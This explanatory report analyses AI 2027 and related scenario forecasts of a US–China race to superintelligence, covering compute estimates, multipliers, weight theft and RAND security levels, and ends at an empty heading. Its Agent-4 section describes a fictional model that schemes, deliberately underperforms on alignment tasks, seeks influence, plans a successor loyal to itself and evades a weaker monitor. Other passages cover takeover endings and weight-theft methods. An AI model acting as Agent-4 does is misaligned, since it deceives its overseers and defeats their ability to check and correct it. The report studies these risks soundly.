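# AI 2027 and Other Dated Scenarios of a US–China Race to Superintelligence

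## What these scenarios are and how they are written

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of one possible future. Its writers try to make it plausible and specific enough to check against later events, but they need not think that exact story is likely. Since 2025 several groups have published scenario forecasts in which American and Chinese projects compete to build AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, released in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, from mid-2025 to about 2030. It has two endings, which depend on whether OpenBrain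 keeps racing or slows down.

A probability forecast gives a number for a narrow question, such as a 30% chance that an event happens before a set date, and a forecaster who answers many such questions builds up a score. A scenario forecast combines so many events that at least one will almost certainly turn out wrong, so readers can grade the individual events but can't score the whole scenario that way. In a wargame, or tabletop exercise, people play the governments and companies, and the result depends on what they decide, whereas a scenario's writers choose the moves for every side. A near-future novel reads much like a scenario, but a novelist can choose whatever events make the better story, while the AI Futures Project gives its goal as "predictive accuracy".

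### Basic concepts

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a rival would want to steal them. In AI 2027 they fill a file of several terabytes. Compute is the specialized chips that developers use to train and run models, and authors often give it as a share of the world total. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

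Developers write down the goals and rules they want a model to follow and then train it on them, but they cannot reliably check whether the training worked by looking inside the model. A model is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. It is "adversarially" misaligned if it also schemes against its developers, for example by behaving well only when it recognizes a test.

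The speed of the AI 2027 story depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in 1.5 weeks. The multiplier covers the time experiments take to run as well as the thinking and coding. It leaves out growth in compute, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of current AI progress. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall AI progress only about 1.25 times as fast (the average of 1.5 for algorithms and 1 for compute).

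The multiplier is also a relative speed, and it does not remove diminishing returns. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the improvements would run out after 18 to 37 days.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors dated the milestones in AI 2027 by estimating how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. With an average speedup of 24 times, a step that would take humans four years takes two months. The scenario has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, which is an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. With these speedups, it reaches superintelligence that December.

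### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

Kokotajlo had tried the form before. In June 2021 he announced a workshop for writing "vignettes", plausible histories of the future centred on AI. Participants were to read each other's vignettes and criticise the weak points. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as a sample criticism. For his own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026.

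Kokotajlo's post held up well enough to establish his reputation. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in text before answering), sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander lists some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: the export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Both assessments come from people who worked on the sequel and are therefore sympathetic, but the correct predictions are specific. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, and he left in mid-2024. He had meant to continue the story past 2026 but "chickened out", as he wrote when introducing *AI 2027* on a forum.

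In June 2024 another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays that presented many of the same elements as an argument rather than a month-by-month story. He extrapolated trends in compute and algorithms and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence following soon after. He also warned that American laboratories were doing far too little to protect their secrets from China, and expected the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence before the end of the decade.

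AI 2027 applied Kokotajlo's 2021 method to that subject. Alexander credits two other writers, L Rudolf L and Josh C, with earlier scenarios, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $2,500 for a good alternative. Later scenarios change the premises. One has three American companies nearly tied for the lead, another has China come out ahead, and AI 2040 depicts a negotiated slowdown.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

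The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. More than 100 people commented, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, according to the scenario's page. Elsewhere, the AI Futures Project says that "more than a dozen" informed the text and that it has run over 30 in total.

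An exercise lasts four hours and has eight to 14 players, who have included staff of AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. It starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The organizers chose that date because they regard it as the last point at which their story is anywhere near a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. Because the games begin with the race already close and the weights already stolen, they offer some evidence about how people in those roles might behave in that situation, but none about whether it will arise.

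AI 2027 notes where its forecasts become less certain as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario and those trends change. It says that progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. By October 2027, the scenario relies on guesses about the strategies of systems more capable than its authors, a task it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

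The year in the title, which has caused confusion, was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later because they left substantial probability for much slower outcomes. Astral Codex Ten reported at publication that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the page saying they did not know when AI like that in the story would arrive.

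The authors wrote the racing ending first, as the outcome that seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely route to a future in which humans stay in control, so the two endings are not meant to be equally likely. The authors think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they recommend neither ending because they reject many of the decisions that people make in both branches.

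### Five scenarios in place of one

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. All start in 2025 and the longest run to 2032, except that one ending has an epilogue reaching to 2196. The scenarios differ in whether AI research automates itself and progress is fast, or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls development or many compete.

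| Scenario | Premise | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and AI stays useful but narrow | A bright winter (cheap local AI spreads); Decentralised mayhem (open models feed a wave of cyberattacks) |
| Big AI | A few American firms dominate the market for AI agents | The agent economy (Europe builds a rival); Silicon blackmail (the firms use Europe's dependence against it) |
| Diplomacy | A rogue AI steals money in 2027 and governments start to cooperate | Licensed utopia (a treaty licenses advanced AI); Unstable pause (the restraint erodes) |
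| Arms race | Washington and Beijing run secret state projects | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI improves itself beyond human oversight | The cognitive revolution (AI runs a prosperous world); Loss of control (misaligned AIs take over) |

Nine yes-or-no questions underlie the two variables, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year, and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The Centre for Future Generations team discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten, and revised the drafts with comments from 20 experts between September 2024 and April 2025. Some of the exclusions are debatable. The team ruled out any US–China arms race in which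 AI does not greatly accelerate its own research, reasoning that governments would not then make AI a national security priority. But the US government was restricting chip exports to China in 2022, when AI could not do this.

The rivalry drives the Arms race scenario. China steals American model weights in 2027, and in July 2028 its president proposes a mutual pause in military AI, which the US refuses because it could not verify compliance. In Hot war, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later, automated command systems on both sides escalate within seconds, and each country strikes the other's datacenters. The story breaks off when the US warns that it will treat the next such attack as a nuclear first strike. In Multipolar world, China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, the American president makes concessions, and outside auditors move into datacenters and chip plants.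 There is no war, but neither side trusts the other, and restrictions keep commercial AI from producing much of its economic value. Rivalry also undoes the agreement in Unstable pause, under which the two countries don't release more capable models but keep developing them in private. In 2031 the American president approves a limited "pilot", China copies it within days, and generals in both countries treat it as a sprint. In Take-off, both governments back national champions, but the endings depend on whether the AIs are aligned and hardly at all on which country leads.

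The Centre's team considered attaching likelihoods to these futures but decided not to, because they wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. This is scenario planning, which the forum post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as judging strategies across several plausible futures. The British government's science office, GO-Science, does much the same in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which builds five stories from six uncertainties. The drawback is that events can hardly prove such a set wrong. The Centre's set is also not an independent check on AI 2027, because Kokotajlo and Lifland sat on its expert group and Daan Juijn, who co-wrote it, reviewed AI 2027. In both works, Chinese leaders put off stealing American model weights because they expect to get only one chance. Given the shared advisers, that agreement adds little to the case that China would reason this way.

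### The case for detail and the case against it

In its 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project argues that detailed scenarios are worth writing, even if most of the details turn out wrong, because they expose gaps that vague plans hide. Its best example is a mistake it made while drafting a new scenario. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they had to write the scene, they saw that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it and changed their own policy priorities to match.

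The essay applies the same test to the aim of beating China to advanced AI. If the United States wins by a year, it could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, bombing them, selling China a licence, or doing nothing while China catches up. Writing a scenario forces a choice that a slogan leaves open. Legal liability for AI companies also does badly on the test. In October 2027 of AI 2027, OpenBrain suspects its best model of scheming while DeepCent is two months behind, and a liability law would not spare the company from choosing between continuing with that model and risking its lead. The essay accepts that liability may still help with other problems. Its test requires only that a proposal's supporters be able to write one plausible story in which the proposal works.

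The objection comes from probability, since adding an event to a story can never make it more likely. If ten developments each have an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%, and with twenty it is about 1%. Yet added events tend to make a story seem more likely to readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and asked others how likely such a suspension was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, even though both events had to happen. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate and never revise it.

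The AI Futures Project concedes nearly all of this. It says anchoring may be the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and acknowledges that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. It also admits that a story hides its writers' doubts, since nobody writes "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area). Its remedies are footnotes and supplements that state the uncertainty, outside reviewers, several scenarios with different starting points, and policies that would also work in other futures. It adds that abstract argument leaves even more confusion undetected than scenarios do.

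This is a convincing defence of using scenarios to test plans, since a missing verification technology is a real gap however improbable the story that exposed it. The defence is weaker for a scenario whose stated goal is predictive accuracy, because the reader wants to know how much to believe. Turning the story back into conditional forecasts partly addresses this. At a *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* that followed the example of Kokotajlo's 2021 post, participants wrote five-stage stories ending in superintelligence, then asked one another how their expected dates would change if they saw a given story come true up to a given stage. Readers can treat AI 2027 the same way. They have most reason to do so for the part before October 2027, because the two endings diverge after that date but rest on the same account of how the United States and China got there.

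## AI 2027: the American and Chinese projects up to October 2027

OpenBrain is ahead at the start of the story. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and by mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. To beat both, OpenBrain's leaders decide to build AI that is good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next.

### Agent-1 and China's response

By late 2025, OpenBrain has a network of datacenters with the computing power of 2.5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024, and the AI Futures Project measures compute in H100-equivalents. OpenBrain uses the network to train Agent-1. By early 2026, the company is using copies of Agent-1 internally, and its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. Agent-1 is also worth stealing, since Chinese researchers who ran a copy could work nearly 50% faster.

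In mid-2026, China has three million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the world's AI compute and twice what it had a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it has added, 800,000 come from Huawei, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports. China's own chips are about three years behind Taiwan's best, and Chinese engineers struggle to make different kinds of chips work together.

The General Secretary has until now preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Party hawks persuade him that China is losing, and he begins to nationalize AI research. Companies must immediately share their findings, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The government also builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge datacenter and secure housing for the researchers. More than 80% of China's new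 AI chips go there.

China uses the CDZ to cope with a compute shortage it can't end quickly. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, worked out its compute figures in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). He expected China's share of world compute to stay at about 13% over the three years to the end of 2027, while the part of it devoted to building AGI rose to 90%. He expected the leading American company's share of world compute to grow from 5% to 20% over the same period. China's project therefore gets most of a small national total, while OpenBrain gets less than a third of a much larger American total. The CDZ has two million H100-equivalents by February 2027, or 40% of China's compute, and five million by August, or 60%.

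### Secrecy and military contracts

In late 2026 the US Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and triples the speed of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to escape, copy itself to other servers and avoid detection, though the tests don't show that it would try. The company cites these dangers when it decides against a public release, but it mainly wants to use Agent-2 for its own research. Only about 200 employees, including ten who work on alignment, know what the model can do, along with 50 government officials and China's spies.

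OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability, because thousands of copies could search for weaknesses at once. The president's advisers talk him out of nationalizing the company, so he only adds security requirements to its military contract. China steals Agent-2's weights the same month, and military and intelligence personnel then join OpenBrain's security team.

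Agent-3, a superhuman coder, arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. The multiplier only rises to 4, because research also needs chips and people with the judgement to choose which experiments to run. Agent-3 does much of its reasoning in long lists of numbers that it passes back to itself, rather than in English as earlier models did. This makes it more capable, but its overseers can't read that reasoning.

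Security against Chinese spying tightens again in May, when the military contract requires clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions. Employees sympathetic to AI safety also lose theirs, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as release to customers and tells the institute nothing about Agent-3.

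By June the multiplier is 10. In July the other American companies release models nearly as good as the coder OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the president sides with OpenBrain. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. By August the White House is mainly concerned with winning. It tightens export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and drafts a plan to take the competitors' datacenters under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. China approaches the US about a treaty without success, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

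Each of these decisions also has motives unrelated to China. Keeping Agent-2 secret helps OpenBrain against its American competitors. Close relations with the executive branch protect the company, because only that branch could stop it, and officials can speed up permits or block state laws. But the threat from China gives the company and the government a shared reason to take them.

The table gives the balance at each stage, using the figures in the AI Futures Project's account.

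| Date | OpenBrain's best model | OpenBrain's multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Not stated |
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 | Not stated | About 12% of world compute; six months behind |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 40% of its compute in the CDZ; steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Getting Agent-2 to run efficiently |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Not stated |
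| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 10% of world compute, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all US companies; multiplier of 10; two months behind |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |

### What a two-month lead is worth

In August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. This means that in one month OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress as it would have made in 25 months without AI, and DeepCent makes 10 months' worth. If both multipliers stayed the same, OpenBrain's lead would grow by 15 months of ordinary progress every month.

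DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, roughly where OpenBrain was in June, and its multiplier of 10 matches OpenBrain's at that time. Since June, OpenBrain has worked at 10 to 25 times the ordinary speed, so its two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress. In mid-2026 its lead was six months, but at a multiplier of about 1.5 that was worth only about nine. DeepCent has therefore cut its lag by two-thirds in calendar time, while the gap in algorithms has at least doubled. This is why American defence officials in the story take seriously the possibility that a lead of a few months could leave the other side defenceless.

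Diminishing returns can shrink such a gap again. Suppose that in August OpenBrain has ten years of ordinary progress left before its current methods are exhausted, and that DeepCent is 50 months behind. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain reaches that limit in just under five months. DeepCent has 170 months of progress to make, which takes 17 months at a multiplier of 10. OpenBrain therefore loses its lead about a year after reaching the limit, unless it uses that year to find a new approach or to act on its advantage. In the story, OpenBrain is close to such a limit by September, when it makes a year's progress every week and will soon run out of improvements to Agent-4's basic design.

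Limited compute also slows the growth of the lead. When multipliers of 25 and 10 are averaged with ordinary growth in compute, overall progress is only about 13 and 5.5 times as fast as usual, so the lead grows by 7.5 months of progress each month instead of 15.

The multipliers depend on how much extra researchers can do when they have to wait for chips. Dean expected experiments to take 35% of the leading company's compute by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, because experiments would increasingly limit the pace of research. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking 50 times as fast, yet algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as usual. AI 2027 therefore already assumes that a shortage of chips wastes most of this labour. If the shortage wastes more than it assumes, both multipliers are too high and a two-month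 lead is worth less than these calculations suggest.

### Does compute decide the race?

In the story, DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. But by August it is only two months behind, while the other American companies were about six months behind in July. Dean expected Google alone to have 16% of world compute for AGI development by the end of 2027, which is more than all of China has in August. DeepCent therefore owes most of its position to one stolen model, which took it past American companies with at least as many chips.

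Estimates of real compute broadly support the scenario's figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published in the same month as AI 2027, gave the United States about 75% and China 15% of the computing power in a set of 500 AI supercomputers. Later estimates for China are lower. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, has used customs records and production data to trace where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

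Smuggling accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That puts the total near two million, in line with the scenario's path from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to three million in mid-2026. China's share of world compute also depends on the unit. Another *Compute Forecast*, on Europe's chip supply, gives China around 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work.

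The CDZ is much further from anything that exists. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's AI datacenter at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. In February 2027 of the scenario, the CDZ has about 25 times Horinger's present capacity. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacenter in the world, so Colossus 2 has a little under 1.2 million H100-equivalents. China would therefore have to build well beyond the capacity of the largest American site, using worse chips. A single site can't show what the Chinese government might do in a national programme, but the comparison gives an idea of how large the effort would have to be.

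China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of that memory as China makes, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. American policy could change the balance much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, according to Epoch AI. China's small share of compute in AI 2027 thus depends on the United States continuing to restrict sales.

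It is less clear that more compute gives a country better models. In May 2025, RAND predicted in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more compute. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate a group of countries around the G7 as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. If that is right, a country with a tenth of the world's compute can keep up with one that has seven times as much.

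These comparisons don't refute the scenario, because in the scenario compute matters most after AI has taken over the research. At that point labour is plentiful but chips for experiments are scarce, so the side with more chips should learn faster. RAND also thought a country's total compute would matter more than the gap between models, because it determines how widely the country can use AI. Parity between models in 2026 shows that compute has not decided the race so far, and suggests that its effect on models would have to become much stronger in 2027 for the scenario to hold.

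### Does one American company lead by months?

The AI Futures Project invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. Having one clear American leader also simplifies the scenario's politics. The president can favour one company, China has one obvious target, and a committee inside OpenBrain can decide whether the United States slows down.

The compute figures give little reason to expect this. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would lead, and projected that by the end of 2027 it would use 20% of world compute, compared with 16% for Google's AGI development, 12% for xAI and 11% for Anthropic. In the story, OpenBrain gets its lead by using AI for research earlier and better than its competitors, and the gain then compounds. If they had similar assistants at about the same time, all the companies would speed up together and OpenBrain would not pull ahead.

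Chip ownership doesn't point to a single leader either. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Both have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes Anthropic as catching up with OpenAI in revenue and funding. None of this directly measures how good each company's models are, and in the story the lead that matters is in unreleased models, which outsiders can't observe. But the public evidence fits several strong companies better than one that is months ahead of the rest.

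If several American companies had similar capabilities, a pause at OpenBrain would give another the lead within weeks, and the government would have to restrain all of them at once. DeepCent would also have several companies to steal from. A different body would then have to make the scenario's final decision.

### The evidence against Agent-4

Agent-4, the September 2027 model, is the first to scheme against OpenBrain. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A smaller part rewarded honesty, but outside a few fields where the company could check the answers, it also rewarded claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. It does not need to escape, because OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy.

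Agent-4's responsibilities include OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and OpenBrain is afraid of Chinese spies, so the company has copies of Agent-4 watch the network for intruders and search for weak points. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 but is less capable and can't follow its reasoning, so OpenBrain has no good way to check the model it relies on to prevent theft.

Agent-3's tests then produce some worrying results. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing those tasks badly and that the noise interfered. OpenBrain's probes, which are detectors trained to recognize patterns inside a model that go with bad behaviour, also indicate that Agent-4 is often thinking about deception and AI takeover,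 sometimes during unrelated work.

Both findings could have an innocent explanation. Models often do better or worse for reasons nobody understands. The probes give false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research. Its good behaviour in tests is also little evidence that it is aligned, because the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work and it can recognize them. OpenBrain's researchers have also deliberately built misaligned models and found that these stay misaligned through training and that the usual methods don't reveal it. This shows that OpenBrain would probably miss a scheming model, but not that Agent-4 is one. The summary of AI 2027 describes stronger evidence, in which researchers find that the model lied about its results, but still calls it "speculative but frightening".

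The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would help design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but worry that DeepCent would overtake them. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits and demand a pause, with support from India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House worries about both the AI and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands the military contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives.

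The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model, Agent-4, that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that nobody has proved Agent-4 is doing so, and that Agent-3 is monitoring it in secure datacenters. They say the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by physical attack, or got a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

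Judging by the scenario's own numbers, a pause would set OpenBrain back but would not give China the lead at once, so the case against slowing down looks weaker than its supporters claim. In August, before Agent-4 was ready, OpenBrain reached a multiplier of 25, while DeepCent's was 10. If OpenBrain could get back to that speed with Agent-3, it would still be moving faster than DeepCent was in August. Its lead would be at risk if DeepCent's multiplier kept rising, or if OpenBrain had to spend months checking all the code and security systems that Agent-4 had worked on.

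The committee's members also have a personal interest in the decision. AI 2027 notes that these OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials would lose a great deal of power if the research slowed. They vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the racing ending and vote to slow down in the other.

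## The theft of an American model in AI 2027

China's theft of Agent-2 eight months earlier is largely why DeepCent is close enough to worry the Oversight Committee in October 2027. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders had begun planning a theft. Their spies were already sending home OpenBrain's research ideas and sometimes its code. The weights were harder to get because they were a huge file on a closely guarded server. China's cyber force thought it could steal them with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security.

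### Steal now or wait

China could steal Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk no longer being able to reach the server. The AI Futures Project gives no odds, so the numbers that follow are only an illustration.

Suppose a stolen model is useful for six months, because DeepCent is six months behind and would have an equally good model of its own by then. In mid-2026 DeepCent works at ordinary speed. Agent-1 would make it 1.5 times as fast, adding three months of ordinary progress over the six months. With an 80% chance that the theft succeeds, the expected gain is 2.4 months.

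By February 2027 DeepCent has its own equivalent of Agent-1 and already works at 1.5 times ordinary speed. Stealing Agent-2 would raise that to three times, adding nine months of progress over six months. China should therefore wait for Agent-2 if it expects a better than roughly 27% chance (2.4 divided by 9) of stealing it in February.

Waiting another month is riskier. Agent-3 arrives in March with a multiplier of 4, so stealing it would gain 15 months. The wait is worthwhile only if the chance of success in March is at least 60% of the chance in February. The president imposes new security requirements on OpenBrain in February, so China has good reason to expect its chance to fall steeply. The illustration leaves out some factors that favour an early theft, such as China's uncertainty about when better models will arrive and the chance that OpenBrain catches the spies while China waits.

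When Chinese leaders see how important Agent-2 is, they order its theft. Someone with high-level access to OpenBrain's servers helps, willingly or not. The thieves copy a file of about 3 terabytes in some 25 pieces, and the active phase of the operation takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic spots an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model, but it starts too late and has too few spies in the right places.

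### How well OpenBrain guards its weights

The AI Futures Project describes OpenBrain's defences on a scale from the American research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each by the most capable attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Attackers' resources | OpenBrain in AI 2027 |
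|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Already past this level |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Early 2026 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 people | Mid-2026 until the theft |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people | After the theft |
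| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people | About 12 months' work from SL3 |

OpenBrain is at SL3 when China steals Agent-2. An operation this important to the Chinese leadership belongs at the top of the scale, where attackers can spend a thousand times as much as those SL3 is meant to stop. The theft therefore doesn't require an unusual blunder by OpenBrain.

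RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These include hacking, bribery, attacks through suppliers and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

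The defences become much more disruptive towards the top of the scale. At SL3 a company gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through restricted software. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its interviewees largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about SL3 and above. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

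In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) applied the scale to real companies to estimate where OpenBrain would stand. His strict test required a company to have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its best model's weights within two months. He put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024, mainly because about 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights and any of them might be a threat. He thought Google might be at SL3.

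Dean expected security to improve little in 2025. Wide access to the weights helps researchers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek was already giving away models close to the best American ones, so American companies had less to protect. He expected security to improve in 2026, once models sped up research enough for a lead to compound. In the scenario, OpenBrain then reaches SL3, mostly by restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of its datacenters. Going from SL3 to SL5 takes about a year, even when the government makes it a top priority.

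Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops. They strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model (one of the most advanced) before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, and a theft before 2030 is a much less specific prediction than one in February 2027. The poll supports the view that a theft is likely at some point, but it provides little evidence about whether China would manage one in time to affect this race.

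### What the theft gives China and what it costs

The theft of Agent-2 gives DeepCent a model it did not have to train. RAND treats weights as the main target for theft because they are the product of the compute, data and research behind the model. A thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, but an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run it for about 750 words.

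Those figures are for a single user, and DeepCent needs thousands of copies. By August it has tested the model, deployed it and trained it further, but a shortage of chips still limits DeepCent to half OpenBrain's pace. It also has to train all later models itself.

China loses much of its access to OpenBrain because of the theft. The president authorizes cyberattacks in retaliation, and the government personnel who join the company's security team make preventing another theft their first priority. Dean expected the number of employees with broad access to the latest research to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 and then 100. Fewer people can then leak the research, and the government can watch each of them more closely.

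In August some Chinese officials propose a second theft, perhaps by sending people into a datacenter. It would gain China less than the first, about two months at most, because DeepCent is only two months behind by then. It would also be harder, because OpenBrain's defences are much better than in February.

### Algorithmic secrets and distillation

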